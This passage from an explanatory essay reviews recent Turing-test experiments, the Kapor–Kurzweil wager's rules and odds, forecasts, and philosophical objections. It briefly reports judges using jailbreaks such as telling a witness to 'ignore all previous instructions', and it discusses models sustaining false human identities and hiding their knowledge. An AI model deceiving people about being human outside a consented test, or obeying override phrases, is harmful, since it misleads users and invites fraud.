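| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
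| LLaMa-3.1-405B, plain | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, plain | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, plain | 17% | 25% | 21% |

GPT-4.5 beat the real person in almost three out of four games when given the persona prompt, but with the plain prompt it did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group.

Turing's forecast of a 30% win rate after five minutes has therefore come true, about a quarter of a century late. With both groups combined, even the plain prompt was enough to reach 30%. But ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, came within three percentage points of that rate among the paid participants, which is a good reason not to treat 30% as a pass.

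The students did better than the paid participants against every machine. They asked more questions about logic and maths, while the paid participants asked more about emotions and tried more often to get witnesses to say something taboo. But students were also more accurate with all but one of the strategies, so their choice of questions can't be the whole explanation. They were also talking to fellow students, so they could ask about campus slang or where to get lunch. Jones and Bergen had given the models some local information, such as the current psychology courses, and the students still mistook GPT-4.5 for the human most of the time.

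The review article *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* cites these results as evidence that machines have now passed the test as first conceived. That conclusion is reasonable if the test is a five-minute conversation with an ordinary judge.

### What it takes to show that judges cannot tell

A machine passes Jones and Bergen's test if its win rate is not significantly below 50%, meaning the results don't show that judges can tell it from a person. A bad experiment makes a pass more likely. If the judges paid no attention and chose at random, for example, every machine would score about 50%.

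Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check whether judges were choosing at random. If they had been, they would have picked ELIZA as the human about half the time, but its win rate was far below 50% in both groups.

The check still leaves room for some guessing. Suppose that a share g of the verdicts were guesses, and that judges who were paying attention always caught ELIZA. Since guessers would pick ELIZA half the time,

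ELIZA's win rate = g ÷ 2.

A win rate of 23% would then mean that 46% of verdicts were guesses. This is probably too high, because some judges weren't guessing when they chose ELIZA as the human. They expected an AI to be polite and helpful, and ELIZA seemed rude or sarcastic. Even that much guessing would not explain GPT-4.5's win rate of 73%, because guesses pull a win rate towards 50%. Without the guesses, GPT-4.5's win rate would rise to about 93%, and LLaMa's would rise from 56% to 61%.

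A small experiment can also miss a real difference. LLaMa won 49 of its 108 games against students (45%). With so few games, the margin of error is about nine percentage points, so its true win rate among students could have been as low as 36%. The evidence that GPT-4.5 passed is much stronger, because its win rate was significantly above 50% in both groups.

Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, so they would have been right 73% of the time if they had reversed all their verdicts. GPT-4.5 evidently differed in some way from the human witnesses. Jones and Bergen accept that this might count as failing a test of indistinguishability, but they reply that real people also differ in how human they seem to a stranger, so a charming person might beat a dull one just as often. That seems a good reason to count the result as a pass, but it means that GPT-4.5 met judges' expectations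 of a person rather than behaving just like one.

*Beyond pass or fail* (2026) distinguishes between judges who fail because the machine's text contains almost no trace of its origin and judges who miss a trace that is there. In experiments with more than 3,800 human judges, people found it harder to detect these traces in GPT-5's text than in GPT-4's. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap between humans and AI* (Nature Human Behaviour, October 2026) reports that machines are getting closer to people in both vision and language.

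Other language models can find some of the traces. In *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), models read pairs of dialogues and picked the one they judged to have a human witness. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78% of the time and OpenAI's GPT 5.5 up to 76%. How impressive these scores are depends on how good the machines in the dialogues were, but they suggest that careful reading can pick up quite a lot.

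People find speech easier to judge than text. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports that human judges correctly classified 84% of spoken dialogues between a person and a machine. Across all dialogues, including those between people, they were right 73% of the time, compared with 63% for the best AI judge. Turing's decision to have the players type therefore still makes the test much easier for machines.

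### What judges asked, and what worked

The judges mostly made small talk. Jones and Bergen found that they asked about everyday activities or personal details in 61% of games, and about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. In 19% they asked whether the witness was human. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, though Turing had imagined judges doing this with chess and arithmetic.

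The judges who did best either said something bizarre, such as a string of random letters, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a model drop its instructions. A typical jailbreak told the witness to ignore all previous instructions. These tactics may work because models were trained on few such conversations. But few judges tried them, and those who did may have been better judges anyway.

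Asking about the weather or human experiences was the least effective way to tell machines from people. Jones and Bergen suggest that models have read enough about such experiences to imitate the answers. This counts against the simplest form of Kapor's argument, though the judge he imagined would have pressed harder than most of the judges in these tests.

When judges explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the witness's style of writing (27%) or the flow of the conversation (23%). Some relied on a feeling. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, includes a game in which a judge was 87% confident that GPT-4.5 was the human because it had "human vibes". Another judge, equally confident, chose ELIZA as the human and wrote "I hope a real human wouldn't be this hostile", apparently about the real person.

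Judges were more accurate when they considered how a witness handled questions, such as whether it kept replying with questions of its own, and when they noticed what it did not know. A language model knows far more than most people, so it has to hide much of its knowledge to seem human, and a witness who really doesn't know something common is more likely to be a person.

### A test in Finnish

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a language model to do worse in Finland because models learn from much less Finnish text than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the formal written language. Before collecting data, they recorded their prediction that Finnish judges would identify the model more often than chance.

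They tested ChatGPT 5.2, which is newer than any model in Jones and Bergen's experiments. Thirty-six people completed the game, each acting as a judge for one person and as the human witness for another. The judge typed a question, saw the two answers side by side, and said which came from the human. After at least three questions, the judge gave a final verdict. Games had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes.

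The prediction failed. Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right (47%) and 16 were wrong. Segersven and Henttonen counted the other three as undecided because the judges had given them the lowest confidence rating.

They also scored the judges' methods by taking the number of correct answers, subtracting the wrong ones and dividing by the total. Guessing would give a score of about 0:

| What the judge relied on | Share of verdicts | Score |
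|---|---|---|
| Signs of a personal self, such as memories and tastes | 41% | 0.14 |
| Language, such as slang and typing errors | 33% | −0.35 |
| What language models can and cannot do | 14% | 0.29 |
| Knowledge of the physical surroundings | 8% | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 5% | −0.11 |

Judges who relied on language did worse than chance. In 23 cases they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, and they were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided six times. One judge asked what advice the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves. The human suggested taking up exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin at eighteen, but the judge decided the model was the human because it had left out a comma and used a colloquial verb form. Language had been the most reliable clue in earlier imitation games, where one group of people imitated another. It failed here because the judges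 did not expect a model to write casual Finnish.

The experiment had only 36 final verdicts, so it could easily have missed a modest ability to spot the model. The results are compatible with judges who would be right nearly two-thirds of the time. The judges also didn't face a weak machine like ELIZA as a check on their attention. Guessing is still an unlikely explanation, since it would very rarely produce 15 wrong answers and two right ones about colloquial language.

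### The persona prompt

The most common complaint about Jones and Bergen's result is that the models needed to be told how to act. GPT-4.5's win rate fell by half without the persona prompt, so perhaps the prompt's writers deserve some of the credit. Jones and Bergen had also chosen that prompt after trying five prompts and seven models.

Jones and Bergen answer the charge that prompting is cheating by arguing that every program needs instructions of some kind. Without any, a language model would fail trivially by admitting to being an AI. Developers could also train a model to behave as prompted without the prompt, and that would hardly change what the test showed. This seems a good answer, and choosing the best prompt in advance is fair too, since they then tested it in new games.

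Jones and Bergen are less convincing when they argue that a model cannot win by superficial tricks alone, since in a three-party test it has to seem more human than a real person. Many judges decided on style, so a model that writes slang may well beat a person who writes stiffly on style alone. Jones and Bergen concede that the human witnesses might have matched GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

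The Week's *AI has passed the Turing test* quotes Bergen's narrower conclusion that models can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out what that takes. The Finnish experiment is evidence that this has changed. Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to the model and asked it to suggest a prompt. It proposed the persona of a Finnish student or worker aged 18 to 35 who types quickly, forgets details and is sometimes evasive. It also warned against lists, balanced arguments and constant friendly agreement, which are chatbot habits.

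The researchers added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer. That removed one possible clue, but they do not know how much it helped. The model may also have learnt from published accounts of earlier Turing tests. Even so, nobody had to design the character it played.

### Longer conversations

Jones and Bergen ran a third experiment with fifteen-minute games to find out whether five minutes had been too short. They recruited 205 people through Prolific, who played 396 games with a median of 22 messages per conversation. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. Both language models passed again, although GPT-5's lead over the human witnesses was only marginally significant.

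GPT-5's 59% is hard to compare with GPT-4.5's 76% among the earlier paid participants, because both the model and the time limit changed. LLaMa is a better comparison because its prompt and the kind of judges stayed the same. Its win rate fell from 65% to 56%, and ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. This suggests that extra time helps judges a little, though with about 150 games in each experiment, LLaMa's drop could be due to chance. Within the fifteen-minute experiment, judges who exchanged more messages were no more accurate.

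Temtsin and colleagues point to the narrower margin and ask whether judges would start to win with a still longer time limit, or none. They also note that a judge in a three-party test must divide the time between two witnesses, and that a machine can use up time by writing long answers. Jones and Bergen's 300-character limit makes that difficult, but judges in the five-minute games still had only two or three minutes for each witness.

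Time limits probably don't explain the difference between Temtsin's results and theirs, since GPT-4-Turbo failed almost completely without a time limit but ChatGPT 5.2 passed without one in Finland. More likely, the later models were better or had better prompts. But the Finnish games tested the model less thoroughly than their length suggests, because the median judge asked only five questions in all. The wager requires a determined judge to question the same witnesses for two hours, and none of these experiments comes close to that.

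### Skilled judges and rewards

Jones and Bergen's judges were ordinary people, and their studies give mixed evidence on whether experts would do better. In their 2024 two-party study, people who knew more about language models, or who had played more games, were more accurate. In the three-party experiments, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots consistently predicted accuracy, perhaps because newer models no longer make the mistakes that informed judges used to look for. But these participants rated their own knowledge, and using a chatbot every day is not the same as studying how it fails. They also got no feedback between rounds, so they had little chance to learn.

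Temtsin and colleagues excluded computer science and philosophy students from their test because Turing said in 1952 that the judges should not be experts on machines. Lay judges are therefore a fair choice for testing his forecast, but their results are weak evidence of whether anyone can still tell a model from a person. Jones and Bergen suggest recruiting experts in AI or psychology to find out.

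Some smaller studies have used judges with other kinds of knowledge. Segersven and Henttonen describe a 2025 Turing test among rock climbers in which the language model knew the facts and the slang but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Questions on such topics are closer to what Kapor had in mind than a stranger's question about the weather. The result suggests that questions about bodily experience may work better when the judge has had the same experience.

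Wellyanto and colleagues set a model the harder task of imitating a particular person. They gave it ten years of private messages written by a team member, then had 20 of that person's friends and colleagues each chat with both the real person and the model. Thirteen of the 20 chose correctly. With so few rounds, the judges may have been guessing, or they may have been able to tell most of the time. The conversations lasted ten minutes at most and had a set topic, partly to keep judges from asking about shared memories, which would have been the best way to identify the model.

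Paying judges for correct verdicts might also make them more careful. Jones and Bergen gave students course credit and paid the Prolific participants for their time, but they leave rewards for correct verdicts to future work. In an earlier round of games between people, Wellyanto and colleagues paid the judge and the person being imitated $5 each for a correct answer, and the impersonator $10 for a wrong one. No machine took part in those games, so they cannot show whether paid judges would catch one. The human witnesses had little reason to work at convincing a stranger that they were real. Rewards could also affect them, and if they had tried harder, the machines would probably have won less often.

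## The two-hour test of the Kapor–Kurzweil wager

None of the experiments so far counts towards the wager, because Kurzweil and Kapor agreed on a test of their own. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules, which Kurzweil prepared in consultation with Kapor. *By 2029 no computer* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) puts the stake at $20,000, which goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. The Long Now Foundation, which runs the Long Bets site, administers the bet.

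### The rules

1. Kurzweil and Kapor each join a committee or send someone in their place, and together they choose a third member. If they can't agree, the Long Now Foundation picks somebody with a "middle ground" position.
2. Kurzweil, another committee member or the foundation calls a session. Whoever calls it also chooses the computer.
3. The committee chooses three judges and three human witnesses, whom the rules call "foils". The judges should not know the foils personally or by reputation.
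4. Each judge interviews the computer and the three foils by text message, for two hours each. That makes eight hours for each judge and 24 hours in all.
5. The foils and the computer try to seem as human as possible. They don't have to tell the truth, and may invent a life history.
6. Each judge says whether each of the four is human or machine, and then ranks them from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human).

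To pass, the computer must meet two conditions. Under the verdict rule, at least two of the three judges must call it human. Under the ranking rule, its median rank (the middle of the three ranks it receives) must equal or beat the median rank of at least two of the three foils.

Suppose the foils are Ann, Ben and Carol, and the judges give these ranks:

| Candidate | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median |
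|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Ann | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Ben | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Carol | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The computer's median of 3 beats Carol's and equals Ben's. A tie counts, so the computer meets the ranking rule even though Judge 2 found it the least human of the four. If Judges 1 and 3 called it human, it passes the test. But if Judge 3 had swapped the computer and Ann, the computer's ranks would be 3, 1 and 2. Its median of 2 would beat only Carol's, and it would fail even if two judges called it human.

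The computer can be any nonbiological system, of any size or price. Kurzweil could enter a model that runs in a data centre, so the wager does not depend on whether a desktop computer can match the brain by 2030.

### Three judges and three trials

Suppose the computer has a probability p of convincing each judge that it is human, and the judges' verdicts are independent. It meets the verdict rule if it convinces exactly two judges, which can happen in three ways, or all three:

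3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

This gives a 22% chance if p is 0.3, 50% if p is 0.5 and 82% if p is 0.73. With only three judges, luck matters a good deal. A machine that each judge catches 70% of the time would still meet the verdict rule in more than a fifth of trials.

The verdicts may not be independent, because all three judges question the same computer. If it has a weakness that any competent judge would find, all three will probably find it. If the judges always agreed, the chance of meeting the verdict rule would be p.

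The rules also call for "at least three" trials in a session, each with its own 24 hours of interviews. Kurzweil did not write down how many of them the computer has to pass. This makes a large difference, as the chances of meeting the verdict rule show if the trials are independent:

| p | One trial | At least one of three | At least two of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 22% | 52% | 12% | 1% |
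| 0.5 | 50% | 88% | 50% | 13% |
| 0.73 | 82% | 99% | 92% | 55% |

A machine with p = 0.5 that needs only one success in three trials is more likely to pass than a machine with p = 0.73 that must succeed in all three. The committee's choice of rule could therefore matter more than a considerable improvement in the machine.

The ranking rule is stricter than it looks. Suppose judges can't tell the machine from a person at all, so every possible ranking is equally likely. Without ties, the machine would finish in the top two half the time. Ties help it, and counting all the possible rankings gives a chance of 9/16, or 56%. Now suppose the judges know there is exactly one computer, and each calls the lowest-ranked candidate the machine. Any computer that meets the ranking rule then also meets the verdict rule, so this machine, or a real person in its place, would pass only 56% of trials.

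To pass a trial reliably, a machine would have to seem more human to the judges than most people do. That is possible, since judges picked GPT-4.5 over the human witness in most of Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. But if the committee required a pass in all three trials, a perfect imitation of a human would succeed only about 18% of the time, so the test would be hard to justify as fair.

### Why GPT-4.5's win rate is not p

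GPT-4.5's 73% win rate in those games is not a reliable estimate of p, because it comes from judges choosing between two witnesses. A judge in the wager gives a separate verdict on each candidate and can call several of them human. The 82% chance that follows from setting p at 0.73 is therefore unreliable too.

Suppose a judge thinks a machine is 90% likely to be human and a real person 95% likely. In a three-party test, the judge picks the person as the human and the machine loses. In the wager, the same judge would probably call both human, and the machine would succeed. Conversely, a judge who gives the machine a 40% chance of being human and the person 30% has to pick the machine as the human in a three-party test, but would call it a machine in the wager.

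The number of humans also affects the machine's chances. If a judge in the wager knows that one of the four candidates is a machine and guesses at random which one, the machine goes undetected 75% of the time, compared with 50% in a three-party test. A win rate from a three-party test may therefore understate p. But two hours with a determined judge should lower p, and nobody has measured by how much.

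Judges in the wager can also ask more questions than judges in the experiments. At the pace of Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute games, a two-hour conversation would have about 180 messages. But Jones and Bergen collected hundreds of verdicts, whereas a trial in the wager produces only three on the computer. A single trial could settle the bet and still give researchers little evidence of how often the machine would succeed.

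### What the committee would have to decide

The choice of judges probably matters most. Kurzweil left this to the committee's "best judgment" and did not require judges to know anything about AI. Jones and Bergen used ordinary people, but Kapor wants a judge determined to expose the machine, and his seat on the committee gives him a say in finding one.

Kurzweil's side could argue for ordinary judges. Where the rules don't settle a question, the committee must follow Turing's 1950 paper as best it can, and Turing made his forecast about an average judge. Kapor's side could reply that the test is supposed to detect human-level intelligence, and that a judge who doesn't know where to look can't detect it. Both positions are reasonable, so the third committee member might have a lot of influence over the result.

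The committee would also have to decide what to tell the judges. If they know that exactly one candidate is a machine, they can compare all four and look for the odd one out. If they don't, a trusting judge might call everyone human, and the result would depend mostly on the ranking. The rules don't specify whether the same judges and foils serve in every trial. Judges who served repeatedly would have time to learn, and three trials would take each foil 18 hours.

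The definition of a human creates another difficulty. The rules exclude judges and foils who have enhanced their intelligence with a machine, whether an implant or an external computer. This presumably stops a judge from asking a language model to search the transcripts for signs of a machine, which models have been fairly good at. Read literally, the rule might also exclude anyone who regularly uses a chatbot to help them think, and by 2029 the committee could struggle to find people who don't.

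Kurzweil and Kapor can change the rules by agreement, but only to remove an inconsistency, make the test fair or workable, or bring it closer to Turing's aim of detecting human-level intelligence. If either is unavailable, the committee can make these changes.

The rules for calling sessions favour Kurzweil. If a computer fails, he can try again with a better one, while Kapor needs every computer to fail until the end of 2029. However, whoever calls an early session must pay for it or raise the funds, and the foundation doesn't have to hold more than two sessions before the final one in 2029.

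### Staying consistent for two hours

A machine that invents a life story has to remember it for the full two hours. A judge can ask about a sister, move on to cooking and politics, and then ask how old the sister was when the family moved house. The human foils can avoid this problem by using their own histories.

Small risks of detection also add up over a longer test. Suppose a machine has a 5% chance of giving itself away in each ten minutes of conversation, and that a judge never forgets the mistake. It would go undetected in a fifteen-minute test 93% of the time, but in a two-hour test only 0.95^12 = 54% of the time. A machine could therefore look almost perfect in the published experiments and still often fail the wager's two-hour test. The judge would also have time to try the jailbreaks and strings of nonsense that few judges used in the short games.

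The calculation assumes that the risk stays the same throughout, but there is some evidence against that. In the fifteen-minute games, judges who exchanged more messages were no more accurate. They may have asked their best questions first, or made up their minds early and kept chatting to pass the time. People also contradict themselves, so one mistake won't necessarily give the machine away.

In one respect, a language model may stay consistent more easily than a person, because it can check every answer against the whole conversation so far. A foil has to rely on memory, and would spend six hours answering questions in each trial. By the third interview, a tired foil might be the one giving short, mechanical replies. A machine's recall might also be too good to pass for human, and the judge could test for this by asking each candidate to repeat the exact wording of something it wrote an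 hour earlier.

### Hiding what the machine knows

To pass as human, a language model must conceal much more than perfect arithmetic, because few people can discuss contract law, organic chemistry and Portuguese verbs equally well. Pauses can disguise its speed, but its knowledge is harder to disguise, because it must predict what a particular person would not know.

In a five-minute game, the model could play a young person who doesn't know much. Over two hours, that character would need a believable pattern of knowledge. Someone who claims to be a nurse should know how to take blood pressure but might never have heard of a famous chess opening. If the machine claims ignorance too often, a judge may suspect that it is avoiding questions, and if it answers everything, the judge can easily tell that it is a machine. Kurzweil expected machines that reached human intelligence to go far past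 it, so the most capable machines may have to hide the most from the judge.

Still, a machine that knows so much can also imitate ignorance. Its training text includes a great deal by people who were confused or mistaken, and it can draw on that to choose plausible errors. Language models have already done this well enough for short conversations. It is an open question whether they can do it for 180 messages, but that seems more like extending a skill they have than learning a new one.

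It seems fair for Kapor to win if a machine fails the test by being too clever, since both men signed up to an imitation test. In a comment on *AGI When?*, a page on Manifold, a prediction market where people bet with play money, one trader recalled a suggestion that such a win would go against the spirit of the bet. The trader disagreed because Kapor's essay is about how hard it is to imitate a human precisely. To remove this obstacle, Kurzweil would have to persuade Kapor that it conflicts with Turing's aim.

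### Finding a machine that will pose as human

The same trader argued that nobody will ever train an AI to lie as much as the test requires, which "pretty much guarantees" that Kurzweil loses under the rules as written. Another doubted that building such a deceptive AI would be wise or easy. A company might reasonably worry that a model able to keep up a false identity for two hours against a suspicious expert could also be used for fraud. The bet also offers developers no money, since the stake goes to charity.

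But "ever" is too strong. In the short tests, language models needed only a prompt, and no special training, to pose as people. Kurzweil needs only one suitable machine. If a developer publishes a model's parameters, as Meta did with LLaMa-3.1-405B, other people can train it further to pose as a person. The judges in the wager would also have knowingly agreed to the deception, which makes it easier to defend than fooling people who think they are talking to a stranger.

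The obstacle may be more serious if only the very best models can last two hours. Their developers could refuse to supply a version that poses as human, so Kurzweil might have to enter a weaker machine. A company could also withdraw a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5, before the committee has organised the session.

### Where the wager stands

The wager still appears to be open. *How hard should the Turing test be?* records that Kurzweil had not conceded by July 2014 and expected a long period of dubious claims that machines had passed. In May 2026, La Nación's *Es científico, trabajó en Google y predice que en 2029 los humanos* reported that he still predicts a pass in 2029 and thinks that date may be too cautious. The newspaper drew on his conversation with the investment firm Bessemer Venture Partners.

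When somebody on Manifold asked when the tests would take place, a trader replied that probably none were planned. Another thought the Long Now Foundation had committed to organising at least the 2029 test, which fits the rules. Traders also pointed out that either man could concede without a test. Kapor might decide that machines had become good enough, or Kurzweil might accept that nobody would supply a machine that would lie.

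### Forecasts

On 9 November 2025, the 525 forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor Longbet?* (2020) gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning. Manifold's traders were less confident, putting his chances at 60% in July 2025 on *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* A separate Manifold market on whether AI will pass the wager's test by the end of 2029 stood at 58% in April 2025 and was listed at 52% in a November copy of Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version of the Turing test?*

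Part of the gap may come from doubts about whether anyone will hold the test. The July market pays out for Kurzweil only if the Long Now Foundation announces that he has won, so traders had to allow for the possibility that a capable machine never enters. The two sites also attract different people, and Manifold's traders have only play money at stake.

Metaculus also has a question on a harder version of the test, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). In October 2025, the median date from 175 forecasters was 10 May 2029. "Long" means at least two hours, "informed" means that the judges and human witnesses are experts on AI and its failures, and "adversarial" means that they all try to make the machine fail. The machine passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least a fifth of the human witnesses, which is a lower mark than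 the wager's.

That median implies a little more than a 50% chance of a pass by the end of 2029, far below the 85% chance of winning that Metaculus gave Kurzweil. The forecasters may have expected the wager's committee to choose easier judges, or the difference may simply reflect who answered each question. The median had also been moving later, from July 2028 when *AGI When?* opened to 10 March 2029 in August 2025. That month, Metaculus' page for the same question showed a one-in-four chance that no machine would pass before September 2033.

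These forecasts are about a year old. A newer Metaculus forecast, from October 2026, has a median date of 8 November 2030 for the first "general AI system" and a one-in-four chance that it arrives by 26 March 2028. The system must reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test that includes images and audio, and must meet other conditions. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* uses the same criteria.

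The dates imply a 25% to 50% chance that such a system will arrive before the end of 2029. The same forecasters ought to think a machine capable of passing the wager's test is more likely than that, because the test uses only text and a computer could win it without passing reliably. But if nobody enters such a machine by the deadline, Kapor wins unless he concedes.

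## Arguments over whether passing would show intelligence

The wager's rules treat the Turing test as a way to detect human-level intelligence. But a machine might converse well without thinking, so Kurzweil could win the bet even if the machine that passed could not think. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block explains that "intelligence" in this debate means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than somebody else.

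### Turing's argument from other minds

Turing declined to define thinking. If the word's meaning depended on common usage, he wrote, an opinion poll could settle whether machines think, which he called absurd. He replaced the question with the imitation game, which he defended in a reply to Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said in 1949 that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". Turing answered that, on this view, the only way to be certain that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and nobody could be certain that other people think.

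Turing did not set out his argument in steps, but it comes to something like this:

1. Nobody can observe another person's thoughts directly.
2. People credit each other with thought because of what they do and say.
3. A machine that passes a demanding Turing test converses as well as a person does.
4. The same behaviour deserves the same credit, whoever or whatever produces it.
5. So people should credit the machine with thought.

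The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* describes Turing's aim as modest. He would have been content if people agreed that they had as much reason to believe machines think as to believe other people do. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Alan Turing, moralist*, treats the fourth premise as a moral plea to judge others by their relevant behaviour instead of by an inner essence nobody can see.

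The second premise is open to doubt, because people have other evidence about each other. Someone who knows she thinks also knows that other people have brains like hers and grew up much as she did. Schweizer argued in 1998 that people also rely on humanity's record of languages, treatises and symphonies, and that machines would need a comparable record. According to the encyclopedia, it is doubtful that anyone reasons this way about a neighbour.

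Block gives an example which suggests that a mind need not work like a human one to be intelligent. Suppose people meet Martians, learn their languages, write for their journals and enjoy their films. Psychologists then discover that Martian minds process information quite differently from human ones. Block says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that the Martians were never intelligent. The example supports Turing, although the Martians did not learn to talk in order to pass as human, and a machine in a Turing test may have been built to do that.

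### Definition, guarantee or evidence

Readers have taken Turing to claim that passing the test is what it means to be intelligent, that nothing could pass without intelligence, or that passing is good evidence of intelligence. An objection that refutes one of these claims may not refute the others.

Block has written that Turing "wanted to define intelligence" in a way that applied to people and machines alike. A definition would make the test infallible, so a machine that failed could not be intelligent, just as a bachelor cannot be married. But Turing accepted that a machine might fail because it did something very different from human thinking that still deserved to be called thinking. He added that this need not trouble anyone if some machine did play the game well, which sounds more like a claim that passing is enough to show intelligence than a definition of it.

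A single coherent description of an unintelligent machine that passes the Turing test would refute the claim that passing logically guarantees intelligence, even if nobody could build the machine.

The philosopher James Moor defended the third reading in 1976. He took a pass to be inductive evidence, which later discoveries can outweigh. For example, everyone would have to reconsider if it turned out that a person had been operating the machine by remote control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also favours this reading and adds that the evidence grows stronger with longer conversations, more skilful judges and more games. Repeating the test answers Bringsjord's objection that an unintelligent machine might pass by luck, but it doesn't help if every judge has the same blind spot.

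How much a pass should change someone's mind about whether a machine thinks depends on how often unthinking machines pass. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 machines think, and 80 of those pass. If 5% of the 900 unthinking machines also pass, that adds 45, so 64% of the machines that pass are thinking ones (80 out of 125). If 40% of the unthinking machines pass, that adds 360, and the share falls to 18% (80 out of 440).

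Passing the Turing test is weaker evidence of intelligence when a machine was built to pass it, because designers can make unthinking machines more likely to pass. *LessWrong*'s *The flawed Turing test* gives the example of an AI built to track rats across a city by someone who had never heard of the test. If that AI passed, it would be very good evidence of intelligence. But nearly everyone in the field has heard of the test, so the first machines to pass will probably be designed for it. Language models fall somewhere in between, because their developers trained them to continue human writing, which is close to what the test rewards, but not to pass the test itself.

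### The Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who speaks only English, alone in a room. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, which he can't read. An English rulebook tells him which characters to send back, based only on the shapes of the characters he receives. The rules are so good that his answers read like a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle held that a computer likewise follows rules for handling symbols without knowing what they mean, and he concluded that running a program is not enough to produce understanding.

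The best-known response is the systems reply. On this view, the man doesn't understand Chinese, but he is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and paper, and the whole system does understand it. Similarly, a Chinese speaker understands the language although none of her neurons does. Searle answered that if the man memorised the rulebook and did every step in his head, he would contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese.

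This answer assumes that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, nothing inside him does. Suppose he grew up in Leeds and the rules produce the replies of a grandmother from Shanghai. Questions about childhood then get answers about Shanghai in Chinese and about Leeds in English. A defender of the systems reply can say that his head now contains two systems, and that his failure to understand Chinese is no evidence about whether the other system does. This doesn't prove that the other system understands anything, but Searle needed to show that it doesn't understand Chinese.

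Intuitions about a room like this are also hard to trust. A man doing one operation a second would need almost 26,000 years to produce a single token of LLaMa-3.1-405B's output, so picturing someone leafing through a rulebook leaves out nearly all of the work. In a footnote, Block reports a similar warning from the philosopher William Lycan. A person the size of a molecule, watching the other molecules bounce about inside a human brain, might find it absurd that they amounted to anybody's experience.

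Searle's argument was about understanding, and mental states more generally. He stipulated that the Chinese room gives intelligent answers, so his argument doesn't count against machine intelligence if intelligence is the ability to answer well. But it does if intelligence means having thoughts, as it does for Block, because it is hard to see how something could think while understanding nothing.

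Searle's argument also bears less directly on the test than people often suppose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the claim that the test is a good one from the claim that a programmed computer could pass it. If Searle is right and no computer could pass, the test might still be a reliable way to recognise a thinking alien. His argument counts against the test only if computers can pass without thinking. That was a remote possibility when the encyclopedia entry was written, but language models have since passed short versions of the test, so anyone who accepts Searle's conclusion now has a reason to distrust at least those versions.

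### Block's machine

Block's counterexample is simpler than Searle's. The number of exchanges that two people could type in an hour is enormous but finite. Block imagines a large team of programmers picking out all those in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by working out what his Aunt Bertha would say, and recording them on tape.

When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues this way for an hour. In a variant, the programmers arrange the conversations as a tree, with one stored reply at each point and a branch for everything the judge might type next.

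Block concludes that the machine can respond sensibly to anything and yet has "the intelligence of a toaster". If he is right, intelligence can't simply be a capacity for sensible conversation. Two systems could behave identically in every possible conversation, yet only one might be intelligent because of how it produces its replies.

One objection is that every machine's intelligence comes from its programmers. Block replies that a machine equipped to learn and solve problems would have an intelligence of its own, whereas his machine only repeats what its programmers put into it. If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. He compares the machine to a man who looks brilliant at chess because he plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other.

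Block adds that the machine would be just as stupid if its tapes had come into existence by a cosmic accident, with no programmers to echo, so copying is not the whole explanation. The machine doesn't count as intelligent because its information processing is so simple. According to the encyclopedia, a defender could still credit it with some intelligence, because it does process information and produces suitable behaviour as a result. That seems unconvincing, since the machine performs the same search whatever the judge asks.

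Pruss (2024) starts from a similar construction to argue that a machine can pass. He imagines Alice, a typical human who wins the game about half the time against other people, and a machine that stores her reply to each finite sequence of questions and answers she might face. The machine would win as often as she does. It is logically possible, but that doesn't mean anyone could make it.

Block knew this objection. He cites an estimate of 10^30 grammatical English sentences of 20 words, supposes that 10^15 of them make sense, and allows 100 sentences for an hour's conversation. That gives 10^1500 possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing against a claim about what intelligence is. This is a good reply if the test is meant to define intelligence or logically guarantee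 it. But if passing is only evidence of intelligence, it matters a great deal whether such a machine could ever take a real test.

### Why nobody could build the table

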